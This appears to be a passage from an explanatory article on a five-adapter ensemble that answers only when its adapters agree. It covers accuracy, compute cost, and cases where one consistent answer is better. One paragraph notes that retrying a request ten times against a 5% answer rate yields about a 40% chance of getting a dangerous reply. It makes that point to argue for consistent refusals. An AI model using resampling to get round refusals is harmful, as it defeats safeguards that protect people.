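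On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to one answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. On questions about a passage of text, it committed 31% to 48% of the time, but only 4% to 8% of the time when the experimenters swapped in the wrong passage. Much of the benefit comes simply from having five adapters. With one of the three models tested, the system was 85.0% accurate on the 80% of passage questions where it was most confident, compared with 84.5% for a simple average of the same adapters and at most 79.5% for the original model.

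The method uses five times as much computing power per answer as a single model, and the experiments covered only short answers. It also misses mistakes that all five adapters share, like the BERT networks' errors on passive sentences.

This method suits the cow in the desert better than the food prompt. If one adapter has learned to label by the animal and another by the background, their labels differ and the system returns both. But if all five adapters give pizza a probability of 30% and sushi 25%, the lower probability of pizza is above the upper probability of sushi, and the system returns only pizza. When the adapters give the same probabilities, the system can therefore return a single answer even if many would be acceptable.

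### Where one steady answer is better

A question about Einstein's birthday has one right answer, so offering several would make the reply less useful. Someone who will act on the first diagnosis they read is also better served by the model trained on single answers, because its first diagnosis was right more often.

Refusals should also be consistent across responses. If an assistant has a 5% chance of answering a dangerous request, a user who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting an answer. Among the models Manchingal and colleagues tested, the adapters built on Gemma committed to a refusal on 97% of harmful prompts. They agreed without a special rule for harmful requests, because safety training had already made refusal the most likely reply for every adapter.

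Developers often want a model to behave consistently even where several behaviours would be acceptable. Yang and colleagues point out that people find a product easier to use when they know what to expect, and a program that reads a model's output may fail if the format changes. A trip adviser can suggest different restaurants to different travellers, but it should remind every traveller who needs a visa to get one.
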